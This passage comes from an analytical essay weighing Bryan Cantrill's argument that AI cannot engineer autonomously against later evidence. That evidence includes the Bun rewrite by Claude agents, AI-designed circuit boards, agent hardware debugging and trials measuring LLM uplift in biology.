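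Shapira defended the proposal in April 2026, days after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. He condemned the attack and invited the AI engineer John Alioto to debate the question in *Did Eliezer Yudkowsky Really Call for VIOLENCE?*. He argued that every serious law or treaty leads to the use of force if somebody refuses to comply for long enough. He said that proposing to let guards shoot a saboteur at a dam is not calling for violence in the ordinary sense, and neither is proposing a treaty that democratic governments adopt and then enforce.

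Alioto pointed out that Yudkowsky's text made no exception for countries that had never signed, and asked whether the signatories would bomb Paris if France stayed out. Shapira partly conceded the point, saying that if only the United States and China made the agreement and then struck other countries' data centers, one could call that lawless and excessively violent. The concession is significant because the disputed sentence comes directly after one about a country outside the agreement. Shapira's defense works for a treaty that nearly every country has joined, but Yudkowsky's text doesn't require such broad participation.

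The "authoritarian" charge is harder to assess. Mowshowitz, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, dismisses similar charges against controls on AI chips as "Obvious Nonsense", since governments already control many goods in this way. But he is defending export rules, and a worldwide cap on computing would restrict much more of what people may do with machines they own. The existing rules that Cantrill would rather enforce and extend also rest on force, but they govern what people do with AI rather than whether they may build it. Such rules make sense if AI can never act without human direction, but they would come too late if AI became impossible to control. The policy dispute therefore depends on whether AI can do engineering autonomously.

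Cantrill was hostile to the movement, but less so to Yudkowsky, its best-known figure. He told the audience that Yudkowsky was "kind of growing on me" and recommended an interview with him, if only to understand what other people were listening to.

### How others received the talk

The New Stack, a technology news site, covered the talk in December 2023. Cantrill shared the article and hoped the talk could rebut those who "sow fear of an AI existential threat".

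Some admirers focused on Cantrill's account of engineering work. Bardoloi (2023), a software developer, called it "the talk I wish I had given" and praised it for explaining why AI was nowhere close to replacing engineers. In his own 2018 talk on whether AI would take programmers' jobs, he had argued that it would only speed up the dull parts. Nielsen read Cantrill's talk as a defense of human values at work and quoted the passages on hiring with approval. Neither post examines the step from engineering to extinction. Both recommend the part of the talk that Cantrill knows from experience, which is the better part.

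Cantrill seems to have reached a similar view. In his annotated list, *Talks I have given, conversations I have had*, he describes the talk as a rebuttal to doomerism and says "it's very unclear if it succeeded" in that regard. He also says it is his only talk to have inspired a reaction video, "and not in the good way!" He may not mean Shapira's, because the remark is undated and the list's latest dated entry is from June 2024, seven months before Shapira's episode. He still stands by the message that engineering is "not merely an act of intelligence" and thinks younger technologists in particular need to hear it.

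## What AI has done in engineering and biology since the talk

In 2023 no AI system came close to designing, building and debugging something by itself, so nobody could test Cantrill's claim that AI "cannot engineer autonomously" against a serious attempt. That changed with agents, which are programs built on an LLM that write code, run it, read the errors and try again, for hours or days. The best-documented attempts are in software. The hardware projects are smaller, and most of the careful trials in biology have measured how much AI helps people rather than what it can do by itself.

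### A program rewritten in eleven days

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, and developers download it more than 22 million times a month. Jarred Sumner wrote it in Zig, a programming language that leaves programmers to free much of the memory themselves. Mistakes in freeing memory kept causing crashes and leaks. Rust, another language, rejects many such mistakes before the program can run. In May 2026 Sumner used an unreleased version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to translate all 535,496 lines from Zig to Rust.

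Sumner (2026) writes in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that the job took 11 days and would have cost an outside customer about $165,000. He thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, so he had reason to make the project look good, but the result has had plenty of use. Willison noted that Anthropic's Claude Code has run on the Rust version since 17 June and that hardly any users noticed the change.

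Sumner made the major decisions. He chose a line-by-line translation over a redesign, spent about three hours working out with Claude how Zig patterns should map to Rust, and tried the method on three files before starting on all 1,448. Two minutes into the full run, the agents began interfering with each other's unsaved work, so he had the instructions changed. For most of the 11 days, he watched the output for problems. When he found one, he usually had Claude change the procedure that produced the bad code rather than the code itself. He also decided when the new version was good enough to adopt.

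Within those limits, the agents did a great deal without him. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, they finished a first draft in about two days, but none of it worked. The agents then fixed the compiler errors and worked through the failing tests until every test passed on all six of Bun's platforms. Cantrill would credit a human team that did this with resilience, but for the agents, a loop that kept assigning the next failure was enough.

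The project also had a kind of teamwork. One copy wrote each piece of code, and at least two others reviewed it. The reviewers saw the changes but none of the writer's reasoning, and they were told to assume that the code was wrong. Sumner deliberately created the kind of ignorance that helped Rick Altherr find Oxide's faulty resistor. In one case, the new code freed memory that another part of the program was still going to use. The compiler accepted this, but a reviewer caught it. The reviewers missed other bugs, and Sumner counts 19 known regressions (things that worked before the port and broke after it), all since fixed. Most came from lines that look the same in Zig and Rust but behave differently. The copies may have shared a blind spot there, though human reviewers could easily have missed these lines too.

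This is strong evidence against the idea that a program can't keep going through days of failure. It is weaker evidence about engineering in general, because the old version of Bun already defined what the new one should do, and the agents could use a test suite with over a million checks to see whether they had matched it. Oxide's engineers had nothing like that when their processor kept restarting. The Bun work is also a single success, described by the person who achieved it, so it doesn't show how often such attempts fail.

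### Circuit boards

AI helped make chips before Cantrill gave his talk. Since about 2020, Google has used a system called AlphaChip to arrange blocks of circuitry on the processors in its data centers. The chips work, but Google's engineers design them, and AlphaChip handles one step. Other researchers dispute how much better it is than ordinary layout software.

The startup Quilter went further in December 2025, when it announced a small Linux computer that its AI had laid out on two circuit boards with 843 components. The company had the boards made, and the computer started on the first attempt. People supplied the circuit diagram, set the constraints and cleaned up the result. Quilter said this work took them 38.5 hours, compared with 428 for a layout by hand. Its system is not an LLM, and people decided what to build.

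General-purpose models have since moved into the same work. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported in September that OpenAI says Astra can lay out a board in KiCad, a free circuit-design program. Astra scored 69.3 on a circuit-design benchmark run by the toolmaker atopile, up from 42.3 for GPT-5.5. An agent can still produce a valid, plausible-looking design that doesn't do what the circuit is supposed to do. *EDA Bench*, a set of 35 tasks in which agents reconstruct boards from public hardware projects, was created because of this problem.

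Hobbyists have ordered the boards anyway. One with more than 15 years' experience in board design had Claude Fable design an earring with 45 lights, a motion sensor and a rechargeable battery. The model made two mistakes around the battery holder. The hobbyist had the manufacturer swap the part, added a little solder, and says the earrings work well. Others describe simple boards that worked immediately or after a small repair. But a designer who tried LLMs on boards with six or more layers, which are closer to what a server needs, found the LLMs hopeless at routing the connections. People also probably post about their successes more than their failures.

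Debugging matters more to Cantrill's argument than layout does, and one small case from July 2026 is surprisingly similar to Oxide's troubles. An amateur writing software for an e-ink screen could not get it to draw on the whole display. The amateur pointed a webcam at the screen, helped Fable write a script that straightened the picture, and left Fable running overnight with instructions to gain full control of the display and confirm it through the camera. Fable had more or less finished in a couple of hours. The amateur had been wrong about the screen's model and resolution, so the written facts were misleading, and Fable found the answer by experimenting on the device itself.

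AI Tinkerers, which organizes meetups for people building with AI, lists a similar demonstration. In a few minutes, an agent connected to a circuit board by USB reads the specification, finds and fixes faults in the board's software, and loads the new version to check the repair.

In both cases the agent could test an idea in seconds, and every fix was a change to software rather than, say, a hair-thin wire soldered under a socket. If one of Oxide's boards had a wrong resistor, such an agent might suggest replacing it, but a person would have to do it. These projects fall far short of bringing up a new server, but they show that a program can repeatedly guess and test on physical equipment, provided that somebody connects the instruments and defines success.

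### What Cantrill has changed and kept

Oxide's own experience with hardware was much less encouraging. In *The history of servers, the cloud, and what's next*, an interview from December 2025, Cantrill answered "Zero" when asked whether AI had been any use there. He then conceded that an LLM could look at a recording of the electrical signals between two chips and help judge whether they were following the rules, but he called that help "absolutely at the edges". He also pointed out that hardware engineers already have expensive software that checks layouts and simulates circuits, so an LLM competes with good tools.

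Cantrill returned to the processor that kept restarting and asked what anyone would tell an LLM about it, other than that it wasn't working. This is a fair objection to a chatbot that relies on a person to describe the fault, but it has less force against an agent with its own camera or probe, like the one that fixed the e-ink screen. He also complained that a prominent doomer who recorded a reaction to his talk had fast-forwarded through the engineering examples, which he considers the main substance of the talk.

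*Using LLMs at Oxide*, the company's guidance, takes much the same view of debugging. The current version, which Oxide has revised during 2026, describes an LLM as "a kind of animatronic rubber duck". (Programmers sometimes explain a problem aloud to a rubber duck to help them see the answer.) An engineer with a difficult bug has little to lose by asking one, "but perhaps also little to gain". The guidance is far more positive about programming, calling LLMs "amazingly good at writing code", but it requires more care the closer the code is to what customers receive. The engineer remains responsible for all the code and has to review it before asking a colleague to.

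Cantrill's position has shifted somewhat since the 2023 podcast, on which AIs were challenged to help engineers before anyone worried about obsolescence. AIs now help his engineers, and in April 2026 he said on Heavybit's *Ep. #89, Software Is the Killer App for AI with Bryan Cantrill* that everybody at Oxide should use them, if only to learn where they fail. He still believes that an LLM is a tool that serves someone else's purpose. In the December interview he agreed with Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, that LLMs have no goals. Cantrill said that a group of people who don't want their startup to die have a goal, but that a prompt is not one.

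The quality Cantrill finds missing in AI has changed more than once. In 2023 he named willpower and curiosity. In *The peril of laziness lost* (Cantrill, 2026), he names laziness, in the sense that the programmer Larry Wall made famous. A lazy programmer thinks hard about a simple design now to avoid work later. Cantrill's example of the opposite is the investor Garry Tan, who boasted of producing 37,000 lines of code a day with LLMs. Cantrill's DTrace has about 60,000 lines in total. Another engineer inspected Tan's website and found that a single visit loaded several sets of testing code, a stray text editor and eight versions of one logo.

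Bun doesn't show whether Cantrill is right about this, because Sumner asked for a faithful copy, which gave the agents no chance to find a simpler design. The complaint seems right, but it is about quality. In 2023 Cantrill argued that a program could not finish the job, and now he argues that it does too much of the job and does it badly. That may be a good reason to keep engineers employed, but it adds little support to the argument about extinction, because a weapon would not need to be elegant.

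### "The contagion of fear"

Cantrill also told Heavybit's hosts that he had predicted people would stop talking about doomerism and P(doom), and that this had "kind of happened". People were worrying instead about whether junior programmers could find jobs. When one of the hosts called the belief in doom a religion, Cantrill agreed.

Five months later Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning about extinction, and the subject was widely discussed. By 10 September, Lichtenberg (2026) was asking in the Fortune article *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* why this warning had spread when so many earlier ones had not.

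Cantrill begins his reply, "The contagion of fear", by admitting that when he was young he caused a needless panic among friends who knew less about technology than he did. He concluded that experts must be especially careful when they raise an alarm, because the public trusts them for their expertise. In the passages that Willison quotes, he says nobody should expect ordinary people to understand LLMs, bioweapons and the biology of extinction, and that whoever makes the claim must explain it. His request in July for a biologist to weigh in is consistent with this view.

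The question is reasonable, since Coxon's knowledge of LLMs doesn't make him an authority on disease. But by the same standard, Cantrill's knowledge of computers doesn't qualify him to call the danger negligible. Biologists had also been giving their views on it for years.

### What the biologists have found

Researchers disagree about how large a barrier tacit knowledge is to making biological weapons. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), a study of the Soviet and American programs among others, comes closest to Cantrill's view. She found that the necessary skills were held by groups of people who had worked together for a long time, and that secrecy and poor management often kept those groups from succeeding even when they had money and written instructions. Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*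 (RAND Corporation, 2025) that people exaggerate this barrier, since much of what is called tacit knowledge can be put into words, and that the LLMs of 2024 could already supply some of that knowledge.

An early trial found that GPT-4 had little effect on how well people answered questions about planning a biological threat. OpenAI reported the results in January 2024. The trial had 100 participants, half of them biologists with doctorates and half students. Some had only the internet and others also had GPT-4. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, GPT-4 raised the biologists' average by 0.88 and the students' by 0.25. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the trial involved no laboratory work.

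Models then improved quickly at this sort of written work. The *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting et al., 2025) has 322 questions about practical laboratory problems, chosen because their answers are hard to look up. Expert virologists scored about 22% on questions matched to their specialties. OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44%. This counts against the view that LLMs can't acquire know-how because nobody writes it down. Perhaps people write down more of it than they realize, scattered across many places. But answering a question about a failed experiment is easier than noticing the failure or fixing it by hand.

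The best evidence on that difference is a randomized trial that the research group Active Site ran in the summer of 2025 and published in 2026 as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Active Site gave 153 people with little laboratory experience a set of real tasks typical of virology. Four of the 77 who could use LLMs completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6%). The LLM group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the LLM group succeeded compared with 55.3% of the internet group, but even that difference fell just short of statistical significance.

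So few people finished that the main result is very imprecise. A rough calculation from those counts gives a 95% range for the effect of LLM access, from cutting the completion rate by more than three quarters to nearly tripling it. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that LLMs made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial therefore rules out a huge effect on a typical task, but LLMs could still have a useful one.

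The trial gives Cantrill's argument some support. Only nine of the 153 participants completed the core tasks, and advice from models that do very well on written tests had no visible effect on that result. However, the participants were novices using models from mid-2025, which several newer generations have since surpassed. The trial doesn't measure how much an LLM would help a trained biologist, who already has the lab skills and may lack only some of the knowledge. It also can't test a superintelligence, or any system that runs experiments itself instead of advising a beginner.

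A project that OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks described in February 2026 comes nearer to that last possibility. GPT-5 designed experiments to find a cheaper way to make proteins without living cells. Cantrill's daughter was right that the program has no arms or legs, but here a robotic laboratory carried out the experiments and sent the results back to GPT-5 for the next round. After six rounds and about 36,000 reactions, the cost of making a test protein was 40% below the previous best. People chose the goal, prepared the supplies, loaded the machines and supervised. The task was easier to automate than most laboratory work because the robots could repeat one kind of reaction thousands of times and each result was a number. Again, the failure rate can't be known from a single success.
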